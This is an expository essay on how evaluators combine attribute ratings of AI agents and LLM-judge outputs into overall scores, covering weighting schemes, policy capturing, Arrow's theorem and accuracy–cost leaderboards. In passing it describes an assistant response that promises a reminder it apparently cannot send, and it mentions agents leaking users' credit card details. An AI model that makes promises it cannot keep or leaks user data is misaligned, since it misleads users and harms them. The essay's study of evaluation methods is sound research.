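Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold by asking physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. This is a better basis than a round number, but it is a little odd that the physicians met only about 34% of the criteria. Every model met more, even though the LLM judge that graded the models was stricter than the physicians it was compared with. Counting 30 items may reward exhaustive answers, which busy doctors have little reason to write.

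The threshold also differs from the gate in the waterfall example because it applies to the total, so an answer can miss the most important criterion and still pass by meeting ten minor ones. Zheng and colleagues report that models almost never reached the threshold on generic points alone, but they acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is. They leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

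Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) combined players' judgments by a simple count in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, a benchmark that tests AI agents in a real-time strategy game. Part of the benchmark generates new mini-games on request. Four experienced players compared 20 pairs of these games on three criteria: whether the game matched the request, was fun and balanced, and was complete. The researchers recorded each player's overall preference in each pair as the game that won more criteria, or as a tie if both won equally many.

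This rule is easy to explain, but it can produce strange preferences. A player who sees a slight difference in fun and calls the other two criteria ties counts as clearly preferring one game overall. A player who finds one game slightly more fun and slightly closer to the request also counts as preferring it, even if it is badly unfinished. The protocol derives the preference from the criteria, so players make no separate overall choice to compare it with.

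The count didn't make the players agree more, either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.58 for the derived preference and ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 for the separate criteria.

### When an equal average matched people's choices

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests equal weights more directly. It asked AI agents to carry out 223 jobs in the 3D-modelling program Blender, such as building a sofa to given measurements. The grading criteria were hidden from the agents while they worked so that they couldn't tailor their models to them.

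Each result gets two scores out of 100. One comes from a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, with 3 points for a major requirement, 2 for a secondary one and 1 for a detail. The weighting is close to equal, because 83.3% of the criteria are major. The other score averages eight ratings of visual quality, including realism, layout and lighting. The final score is the average of the two.

To check the scores against human judgement, three people compared each of 150 pairs of results. Fang and colleagues kept the 147 pairs on which at least two of the three agreed, and counted how often each score gave the same answer as the majority:

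| LLM judge | Rubric score, all pairs | Visual ratings, all pairs | Equal average, all pairs | Visual ratings, 70 close pairs | Equal average, 70 close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 73.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 56.5% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 57.1% | 55.7% |

Over all the pairs, the equally weighted average agreed best with the human majority for every LLM judge, but it beat visual ratings alone by only 5, 2 and 3 pairs out of 147. On pairs with similar scores, the average was better for one judge, equal for another and one pair worse for the third.

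This supports using both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that equal weights are best. The comparison with human judgments covers only the rubric, the visual ratings and their equal average. Giving three quarters of the weight to visual quality might have agreed with people more often.

Ties may also partly explain the rubric score's poor performance. With about 12 criteria per task, two results can easily get the same score, which counts as a disagreement unless the human majority also called it a tie. Ties are less likely with the visual ratings, which have more possible totals, and less likely still when the two scores are averaged.

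### Deriving the weights and testing them

The usual objection to fixed weights is that they are arbitrary. If a picture counts for 0.2, it is hard to say why it shouldn't count for 0.3. The mathematician Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process breaks this choice into smaller ones. The evaluator compares the attributes two at a time and rates how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9.

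Suppose an evaluator thinks that the picture is twice as important as the location, the location twice as important as efficiency, and the picture four times as important as efficiency. The answers go into a table, or matrix:

| | Picture | Location | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Location | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the entries of the vector **w** that satisfies A**w** = λ**w**, where A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which multiplying by A stretches **w**. Here the answers are perfectly consistent with one another, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when scaled to sum to 1.

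People's answers don't always fit together so well. The evaluator might say that the picture is twice as important as the location, the location twice as important as efficiency, and efficiency twice as important as the picture. The method measures this with a consistency ratio,

(λ − *K*) / ((*K* − 1) × *R*),

where *K* is the number of attributes and *R* is the average value of (λ − *K*) / (*K* − 1) for matrices filled in at random. For perfectly consistent answers λ equals *K*, so the ratio is 0. For the circular answers λ is 3.5 and the ratio is about 0.43. The calculation still produces weights, one third for each attribute, but they say little about what the evaluator thinks.

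In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had language models make the comparisons of importance and accepted consistency ratios up to 0.15. Above that limit, their program adjusts some of the answers and, if that fails, prompts the model for new ones. The final matrix is therefore consistent partly because the program has changed the judge's stated priorities. The researchers also tried a "fuzzy" version, which replaces each number with a range that is narrower when the judge is more confident. The method helped weaker LLM judges pick the better of two responses, but helped the strongest one little or not at all.

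The analytic hierarchy process makes it easier to see where weights come from and whether they contradict one another, but it can't show that they are right. An evaluator who consistently judges efficiency to be nine times as important as everything else will get a perfect consistency ratio, even though the resulting ranking of waterfalls will be poor. The overall score is normally still a weighted sum, so strengths can make up for weaknesses unless the evaluator also adds a gate.

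A better reply to the charge of arbitrariness is to change the weights and see whether the result changes. Fang and colleagues tried five weightings, from visual quality alone to the rubric alone. The only change in the ranking of 13 AI systems was that Grok-4.6 and Opus-4.8, which both score 57.0 overall, swapped seventh and eighth place. They also weighted all nine task categories equally, although the largest has 72 tasks and the smallest 9, and again only two neighbouring systems swapped places. Someone who dislikes the half-and-half average therefore has little reason to reject the ranking.

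The ranking is more stable than the scores for individual results. Across 2,899 results, the rank correlation between the rubric and visual scores was 0.63, which means many results scored much higher on one than on the other. These differences largely average out over 223 tasks, but they may not in a competition with four tasks or in one pair of videos.

The 2021 BASALT result fails the same kind of test. Suppose the waterfall task has weight *w* and the other three tasks share the rest equally. KAIROS then beats obsidian only if *w* is above about 0.23, and the organisers' equal weighting put it at 0.25. Few people would claim to know that a waterfall deserves 25% of the marks rather than 22%, so it is fairest to call the two teams tied. For the invented waterfall pair, A wins if efficiency and human-likeness together have more than half the weight and B wins if they have less, so a reader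 can at least see what the disagreement is about.

Testing different weights only helps if the evaluator decides beforehand which weights are reasonable. Otherwise, people can pick weights extreme enough to overturn a result they dislike, or a range too narrow to challenge one they like. One way to narrow the range is to estimate weights from judges' overall choices. The evaluator should also try different rules. However efficiency, human-likeness, location and picture are weighted, other strengths could still outweigh a missing waterfall unless the rule requires a finished waterfall or gives it a large enough weight.

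## The case for learning the weights from overall choices

A judge may see at once which of two waterfalls looks better but not know whether the picture counted for 0.3 or 0.4 in that judgement. Instead of asking judges for weights, an evaluator can collect their overall verdicts and attribute answers for many pairs, then find the weights that best predict the verdicts. This still produces a formula that anyone can inspect, but the weights come from the judges' choices rather than the evaluator's opinion.

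Psychologists call this policy capturing. It grew out of the lens model of Egon Brunswik, in which people can't see directly what they want to know and have to infer it from imperfect cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Brunswik's student Hammond with pioneering the model's use in studying clinical judgements. According to *Error Parsing*, he first applied it in 1955, to clinical psychologists who were predicting people's IQs from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. *Determinants of linear judgment* traces the statistical version to a series of papers from 1964 and writes it as

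*Y* = *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *βₖXₖ* + *ε*,

where *Y* is the person's judgement, the *X*s are the cues, the *β*s are the weights that the person gives them, and *ε* is whatever the cues leave unexplained.

Hammond's psychologists were predicting IQ, which can be measured, so a researcher could also work out which weights would have predicted it best and compare them with the weights fitted to the psychologists' own judgments. Weights fitted to BASALT verdicts could show what the judges valued, but not whether they were right to value it.

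### From verdicts to weights

When the judgement is a choice between two agents, the usual model is logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(*b* + **w**·**d**).

**d** lists the attribute answers, coded as before (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for a draw), **w** lists the weights, and **w**·**d** is the weighted sum of the answers. The intercept *b* captures any tendency to choose A regardless of the answers, such as a habit of favouring the video on the left. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative total gives one close to 0.

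Take the earlier pair of agents, in which A moves more efficiently and looks more human while B has the better location and picture. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.2 for efficiency, 0.9 for location, 1.4 for the picture and 0.5 for human-likeness, with *b* = 0. The total is

0.2 − 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.5 = −1.6,

so the model predicts that the judge will prefer A with probability 0.17. If A had taken the better picture instead, the total would be 1.2 and the probability 0.77.

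These weights don't have to add up to 1, and their overall size matters. Doubling them all would leave B as the favourite but cut A's chances from 0.17 to 0.04. Large weights describe a judge whose verdicts follow closely from the attribute answers, and small ones describe a judge whose verdicts are harder to predict. (Careless attribute answers also tend to shrink the weights.)

To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the judges' verdicts most probable. The invented weights give B a probability of 0.83, so this pair supports them if the judge chose B and counts against them if the judge chose A. The computer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the weights give to the judges' verdicts, and adjusts the weights until the sum is as high as possible. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data,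 and then check its predictions on pairs that they held back.

The BASALT waterfall data would provide about 470 verdicts for learning the weights, because the simple model has only two outcomes and can't use the draws. That might be enough for one set of weights, but not for a separate set for each of the 65 workers. A shared set can be misleading. If half the judges cared only about the picture and the other half only about efficiency, the model would give the two attributes equal weight. When the attributes favored different agents, it would give each agent a 50% chance of being chosen, even though every judge's choice would be predictable.

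### Whether models can report their own priorities

Estimating weights from overall choices would be less necessary if judges could state their weights accurately. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this ability in language models from four families, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options described by four attributes and named the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice required a trade-off.

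Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. It predicted 80.4% of the choices. Weighting the attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes that each option won predicted 63.4%.

This is consistent with Dawes's finding that equal weights did slightly better than estimated ones. He was predicting students' later grades, whereas Freedman and Toni were predicting the judges' own choices. Freedman and Toni also left out every problem in which one option was at least as good on every attribute, which is where the weights matter least.

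The fitted model also shows which attribute contributed most to a choice. For the waterfall pair, it is the picture, which adds 1.4 to B's side. The attribute that the language model named as most important matched the fitted model's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. When asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the same language model did no better, at 61.3%.

In some of these mismatches, the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest fitted contribution in 42.0% of cases where the top two were closest, and in 11.0% where they were furthest apart. But Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model had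 named changed it 36.0% of the time. When the two disagreed, the fitted weights were usually the better guide to what the model would do.

That is good evidence for fitting weights to LLM judges' choices instead of asking the judges for their weights, at least for simple choices. It is weaker evidence about judging agents, because the models could read each attribute's level in the prompt. A BASALT judge has to watch the videos and decide which location is better before weighing location against other attributes, and two judges may already disagree about which location is better.

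### What judges see and what they value

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources of disagreement. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and asked 21 LLM judges which response in each pair was better overall. In separate prompts, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, humour and factual accuracy. The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million model calls. The responses were all written text, such as chatbot answers and summaries, so the study didn't test how models judge an agent's actions.

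Judges often agreed about the attributes while disagreeing about the winner. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, pairs of judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs who chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time.

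However, the 85.9% figure overstates agreement because it covers only comparisons in which both judges gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges disagreed about the winner, 22% of comparisons met that condition. The overall verdicts weren't filtered this way, because each judge gave them in only one order. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on the winner 76.7% of the time, so agreement was no longer higher on attributes. Even then, judges who disagreed about the winner agreed on 69.5% of attribute comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

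Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Across all 21 judges, those whose verdicts differed agreed on final-answer correctness 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Average agreement was 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the largest fitted weights and 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest. Two judges with the same priorities can therefore choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is correct.

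Some differences in judges' priorities seem to be real. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's own verdicts, and it predicted about 82% of them. To check whether the weights were reproducible, they split the data in half, fitted each half separately and correlated the two sets of weights. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the correlations were between 0.911 and 0.986. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. In a simulation where all the judges had identical weights, that correlation was 0.944, so chance alone can't account for the differences between judges.

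Different readings of the attributes don't explain why the judges' weights differ either. The researchers refitted all the judges using the majority's attribute answers, and the average correlation between their weights was still only 0.575. In the new fits, Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges both gave consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. That fell to 7.5% with at least 40 such attributes, although those cases may have been easier to judge. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from qualities that weren't on the list, or from the size of differences, since the answers recorded only more or less.

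Another test suggests that judges' attribute answers matter at least as much as their weights. When the researchers replaced a judge's weights with those of another model, accuracy in predicting its verdicts fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they kept the weights and replaced the attribute answers, accuracy fell to 73.9%. The two replacements aren't the same size, and Cao and colleagues warn against treating the drops as a measure of how much each factor contributes. Still, an evaluator who changes only the weights will leave a good deal of disagreement in place.

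They also ran a small study in which seven people compared 21 pairs of responses, plus two control pairs. Excluding the controls, people agreed about the winner 57.6% of the time and about the attributes 92.8% of the time. For one pair about choosing a stand mixer, they all agreed on all three attributes but split evenly over which response was better. The researchers had picked the 21 pairs because models disagreed about them, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. The study shows that people can agree on the attributes and still disagree on the winner, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

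### Fitting the weights to someone else's verdicts

An evaluator can also learn weights that combine an LLM judge's attribute answers to predict other people's verdicts. In an early example, *LLM-Rubric* (2025, first presented at a conference in 2024), Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about conversations between users and an IT help assistant. Eight were about attributes such as conciseness and the quality of citations, and the ninth was about the user's overall satisfaction. They then trained a small neural network on the answers to predict how satisfied each human judge would say the user was. Some of the network's weights were shared by all the judges, and others were specific to one judge.

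On 223 real conversations, GPT-3.5's direct answer about satisfaction correlated at 0.14 with the human ratings. Training the network on that answer alone raised the correlation to 0.21, and adding the eight attribute questions raised it to 0.35. Without the judge-specific weights, the correlation fell to 0.20, which suggests that the judges differed in how they used the scale or what they cared about.

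The paper also reports that the full system halved the typical error, but this is hard to reconcile with its correlations. On the artificial conversations used for training, always guessing the average gave a typical error of 0.82 points, and the system's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings. If the 0.82 error and the correlation come from the same set of ratings, the system's error should be at least about 0.75 points, but the paper reports 0.40 points. The correlations are the safer figures to use because they support a more modest claim.

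Hashemi and colleagues then gave the network the human judges' own answers to the eight attribute questions. The correlation on real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72, so most of the room for improvement lay in GPT-3.5's attribute answers rather than in how the network combined them. (The human answers may have had an unfair advantage, because a judge's general impression of a conversation can colour the answers about its attributes, which is known as the halo effect.)

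Cao and colleagues did something similar with newer models and a simpler formula. For each dataset, they fitted 87 weights to three quarters of the reference labels and tested the weights on the remaining quarter. The labels record which response people, another AI system or a benchmark had marked as better. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% for the judges' original verdicts to 71.97% with the fitted weights, and every judge's average improved.

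A good part of this gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench. In the researchers' sample from it, the right answer was always written plainly and the wrong one was more elaborate, so a formula could do very well by penalising length and formatting. Agreement there rose by 29.37 points. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points, which is still useful.

The researchers also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, in which further training changes the language model itself. The table gives the percentage of held-out labels that each method matched, using either 256 labels per dataset or all the training labels:

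| LLM judge | Original verdicts | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

Reweighting was better for all four judges with few labels, but fine-tuning was better for three of them with all the labels. This is expected because 87 weights are much easier to learn from a few hundred verdicts than changes to a whole language model, but can express much less. The researchers ran each fine-tuning only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

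Reweighting needs few labels but many attribute answers. Asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls for every pair. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.4 points and would need 12 calls. The researchers had to collect answers for all 87 attributes first to identify the six, though an evaluator would have to do this only once.

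They also put the same six attributes into the prompt as a rubric and let the judge decide how to combine them. Reweighting matched the labels more often than this rubric did for three judges and was 0.07 points behind for the fourth. If an evaluator already knows which verdicts the judge should reproduce, it seems better to calculate the weights than to describe the criteria and rely on the judge to weigh them properly.

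### When attributes rise and fall together

A model can predict verdicts well even if its individual weights mean very little. Suppose that in every waterfall comparison the agent with the better location also takes the better picture. The answers on location and picture then always match, so we can learn only the sum of the two weights from the verdicts. In the earlier example that sum was 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3. Weights of 2.3 and 0, or 0 and 2.3, would give the same predictions.

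The difference appears when a new agent finds a beautiful site but photographs it badly. If the two agents tie on everything else, the original weights give the new agent a 38% chance of winning. Putting all the weight on location raises that to 91%, and putting it all on the picture lowers it to 9%. We can't tell from the old verdicts which prediction is right. A penalty for large weights would make both weights 1.15, but that even split would come from the penalty rather than from the judges' preferences.

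Attributes are rarely identical, but strongly correlated attributes cause a milder version of the problem. In an ordinary regression with two attributes that correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty of each weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. An evaluator would need roughly five times as many verdicts to reach the same precision. The BASALT form creates some of this correlation, because the answers on location and picture both depend on which agents made a waterfall.

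The 87 attributes on Cao and colleagues' list overlap a lot. Depth has the smallest average weight, but the list also includes explanatory depth, breadth, elaboration and level of detail. Even if a judge cares a lot about depth, it could still get a tiny weight because the other four attributes already predict the same choices. In LLM-Rubric, removing the question about redundancy barely changed the predictions. That may mean the judges didn't mind repetition, or that the question about conciseness already covered it.

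The high reproducibility of the weights in *JudgeProfile* also depends on having tens of thousands of pairs. Within single datasets, the correlation between weights fitted to different halves of the data ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. The lowest correlation came from a dataset with 807 pairs, slightly more than BASALT has for waterfalls, although BASALT would need far fewer weights.

*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* acknowledges that different measures of a cue's importance often disagree when the cues are correlated. It recommends the plain regression weight, which is how much the overall rating should change when one cue changes by one unit and the others stay the same. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has never seen one cue change without the other. Collecting different pairs would help more. The BASALT organisers could find and show judges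 pairs of videos in which one agent has the better location and the other has the better picture.

### What a weighted sum misses and what it copies

Judges may also follow rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as a gate that rules out any agent without a waterfall. Under a fixed rule, giving the finished waterfall a large weight works as a gate, but in this model it only approximates one. With a weight of 4, an agent that made no waterfall but won the other four attributes would have a total of 3 − 4 = −1, and the model would still give it a 27% chance of being preferred. If real judges never preferred such an agent, the best-fitting weight would keep growing until the penalty stopped it.

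A judge might also care about location only when both agents have built something. The evaluator can account for this by adding a term that is zero unless both agents have built something, but each such term needs its own weight. Adding a term for every pair of attributes in the waterfall form would mean estimating 21 weights instead of 6 from the same 470 or so verdicts.

It is unclear how often this matters. Freedman and Toni also tried a more flexible model that could treat every combination of attribute differences separately. It predicted 80.6% of choices, barely more than the 80.4% for the simple sum. But none of their attributes was a precondition for the others, as making a waterfall is for photographing one, so the test was easy for the simple model.

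*JudgeProfile* reports a more worrying result on JudgeBench, a dataset that includes many comparisons of correctness. Reweighting lowered average agreement with the labels by 2.35 points. The overall verdicts of the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, matched 93.5% of the labels, but the weighted sum of its attribute answers matched only 80.5%. This may be partly because there were only 463 labels for fitting 87 weights. But Kimi-K3's overall verdicts clearly reflected something that the sum didn't recover, which is also the main argument for trusting overall verdicts.

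A model that predicts every verdict perfectly will also reproduce the judge's mistakes. Some are easy to remove. If a judge favours the left-hand video and the evaluator has assigned the sides at random, the intercept *b* captures that preference, and the evaluator can set it to 0. A preference for long answers is harder to correct, because length may indicate completeness. In Cao and colleagues' data, choosing the wordier response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. Weights learned from the first would do badly on the second, and fitting the model can't show which set of labels is the better one to copy.

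One case in their human study shows how people's mistakes can be misread as their priorities. A user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. One response explained that it had no sense of time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, while the other promised to send the reminder. All seven people found the first response more open about its limitations and the second more direct, and four of them preferred the second. If the assistant had no way of sending reminders, it could not keep that promise. A model fitted to such verdicts would give directness more weight than openness about limitations, even though the people may just have believed the promise.

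This is a reason to treat fitted weights as a first draft. An evaluator who sees that human-likeness has a weight of 0.5 can decide that it is irrelevant to making a waterfall and set the weight to 0, which lowers agent A's chances in the example from 0.17 to 0.11. But the attribute should stay in the model during fitting. If human-like agents also tend to take better pictures, leaving it out would add some of the effect of human-likeness to the picture's weight, and the evaluator could no longer remove it.

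## The case for reporting attributes without a single verdict

Fitted weights reflect the priorities of the judges whose verdicts the evaluator collected. A user with different priorities has little reason to adopt them, or to adopt weights that an evaluator chose in advance. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested AI agents on nine benchmarks and recorded the cost of each run. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A laboratory with thousands of routine analyses to run might choose o4-mini, while someone with a single analysis that has to be right might choose GPT-5. An evaluator who combines accuracy and cost into one score makes that choice for both of them.

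An attribute profile leaves the decision to each reader. Milani and colleagues recommend something close to this for BASALT, advising people who evaluate future agents to keep the attributes separate. But their benchmark rules also require a TrueSkill rating, so the profile accompanies an overall verdict.

### When nobody needs weights

Some comparisons don't depend on how a reader weights the attributes. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. No set of non-negative weights can then rank the other agent higher. Milani and colleagues report that no machine learning algorithm in their charts outperformed the human players on any attribute. A reader can therefore conclude that the humans were better without deciding how much each attribute matters.

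Dominance helps much less when comparing agents of similar ability. Suppose the attributes are unrelated, there are no ties, and each agent has an even chance of being better on each attribute. Then one agent dominates with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of attributes. That is 50% for two attributes, about 13% for four, and under 2% for the seven comparative questions on the cave form. Good agents tend to be good at several things, which raises these figures. But each extra attribute gives the weaker agent another chance to be better at something, and being better on one attribute by any margin prevents dominance.

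### A cycle among three agents

A reader who gets no answer from dominance might count the attributes that each agent wins. Suppose three agents finish in this order:

| Attribute | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | X | Y | Z |
| Location | Y | Z | X |
| Style | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on efficiency and style, Y beats Z on efficiency and location, and Z beats X on location and style. Each agent loses to another on two of the three attributes, so counting attribute wins doesn't identify a best agent.

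A knockout would produce an arbitrary winner, because the agent that sits out the first round always wins. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. If X meets Z first, Z wins and then loses to Y. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny use the same pattern of rankings in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* to explain why an amendment has an advantage if parliament votes on it late.

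If every ranking of the agents is equally likely on each attribute, three agents and three attributes produce a cycle about 6% of the time. With 11 candidates and 25 voters, Bouyssou and colleagues put the chance that no candidate beats all the others at about one half, though they call the assumption of equally likely rankings questionable. Attributes of the same performance are usually correlated, so cycles are probably rarer in practice.

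### Arrow's theorem with attributes as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any voting rule could avoid such problems. His framework also fits attributes, because the agents can be ranked on each attribute much as each voter ranks candidates. Arrow and Raynaud studied this version of the problem in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, for industrial decisions where the criteria may conflict or have no common measure.

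The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions. With attributes in place of voters, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of attribute rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if X ranks strictly above Y on every attribute, X ranks strictly above Y overall.
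- Non-dictatorship: there is no single attribute such that whichever agent is strictly better on it always ranks strictly higher overall, whatever happens on the other attributes.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how X and Y compare with each other on each attribute.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three agents and at least two, but finitely many, attributes.

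Counting attributes won can produce cycles, so it fails the condition of social ordering. Adding up each agent's ranks avoids cycles but fails independence, as an example from Bouyssou and colleagues shows. Suppose agents P, Q, R and S finish in that order on both efficiency and location, while the order on style is Q, R, S, P. Q's ranks add up to 5 and P's to 6, so Q comes first. If R and S withdraw, P's ranks add up to 4 and Q's to 5, so P comes first, even though neither agent has changed. This would be a serious problem on a leaderboard where agents are added and removed.

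Some of Arrow's conditions matter less for attributes than for voters, because an attribute that never counts isn't being treated unfairly, as a voter would be. For example, a buyer who cares about accuracy above everything else can rank agents by accuracy and use cost only to break ties. This makes accuracy a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it may still be a good way to choose.

The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up the strengths of different people's preferences, but an evaluator may be able to compare scores on different attributes. Suppose the three agents in the cycle get these scores out of 10:

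| Agent | Efficiency | Location | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

The order on each attribute is the same as before, but X now has the highest total because it leads on efficiency by a wide margin. An equally weighted sum meets all five conditions once we restate them for scores instead of rankings. In particular, the order of two agents depends only on their own scores, so a third agent can't change it.

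This works only if a point of efficiency is worth as much as a point of location or style. If it is worth a third as much, Z overtakes X by 13.3 to 13. The starting points of the scales don't matter, since adding 2 to every efficiency score leaves the gaps unchanged. An evaluator can rank agents by their median grade without even saying how far "good" is from "excellent", as long as "good" means the same for location as for style. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such grades as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

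Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out an overall score. It shows that rankings alone don't contain enough information for a rule that meets all five conditions, so an evaluator who wants such a rule has to make the attributes comparable. The BASALT form collects only rankings. For example, it records who found the better location but not how much better it was. A supporter of attribute profiles can accept this and still ask who should decide how much a point of efficiency counts.

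### Benchmarks that keep the scores apart

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build browser games from scratch for 108 tasks in 14 genres. They report four main scores out of 100 and don't combine them. Automatic tests check whether the game's code follows the specification. Another agent plays each game and records key moments, and an LLM judge uses the recordings to assess the 3D presentation and playability. People also play two games built for the same task, without knowing which agent built which, and vote for the better one. The preference score is an agent's expected win rate against an average opponent.

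| Agent | Function | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra follow their specifications about equally well, but players like Astra's games far more. This may be because the agents debug differently. In the development logs, 63.5% of Kimi K3's debugging consisted of type checks and isolated tests, which never display the game, while about 90% of the two GPT agents' debugging consisted of full builds and browser tests. The comparison covers only four agents, so this explanation still needs testing.

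Human preference is an overall verdict rather than an attribute, though, because players vote for the better game. Like the BASALT organisers, Bai and colleagues collect an overall verdict and use narrower scores to help explain it. They also report the narrower scores as results in their own right.

A profile is useful only if each score measures its own attribute. Bai and colleagues tested this on an early subset by altering a game. Removing the effects that show a hit or an action lowered the score for control but not for presentation. Repainting the scene in one flat colour lowered presentation and left control unaffected. But when the LLM judge compared the playability of two games side by side, the repainting also lowered its rating of control. In the benchmark, the judge therefore rates playability one moment at a time, without seeing another game.

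Kapoor and colleagues report only two main measures, accuracy and cost. They draw a frontier through the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. On average, fewer than a third of the models are on it, so a user can discard most of them without deciding how much to pay for more accuracy. The most expensive run is on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

The frontier depends on how the researchers measure cost. Claude Opus 4.1 is on it in one of eight benchmarks when they use dollars and in three when they use tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues point out that accuracy also misses some important differences, since an agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks a user's credit card details. According to the website of Princeton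 University's *HAL* project, the team has paused adding new models to the leaderboard and is now measuring reliability, including consistency and safety.

### Someone still has to choose

A competition has to award its prize to someone, and a company may be able to buy only one agent. Training requires such choices even more often. If an update makes an agent faster but its pictures worse, the developers need a way to decide whether to keep it, and two separate scores don't provide one.

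If a report gives no total, readers who have to choose will combine the scores themselves, with weights that nobody has written down, and may do it badly. Princeton University's website warns that one-dimensional leaderboards hide differences in cost, yet its front page lists the top three agents on each benchmark by accuracy. For one set of software repairs, an agent that scored 68.0% for $1,351 appears above another that scored 68.0% for $506. Readers can see the costs, but those in a hurry get a ranking that ignores them.

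An evaluator can help them by reporting which conclusions hold over a range of weights. The same website gives these results for a benchmark of competitive programming:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 53.1% | $24.60 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 64.8% | $77.28 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 69.1% | $116.63 |

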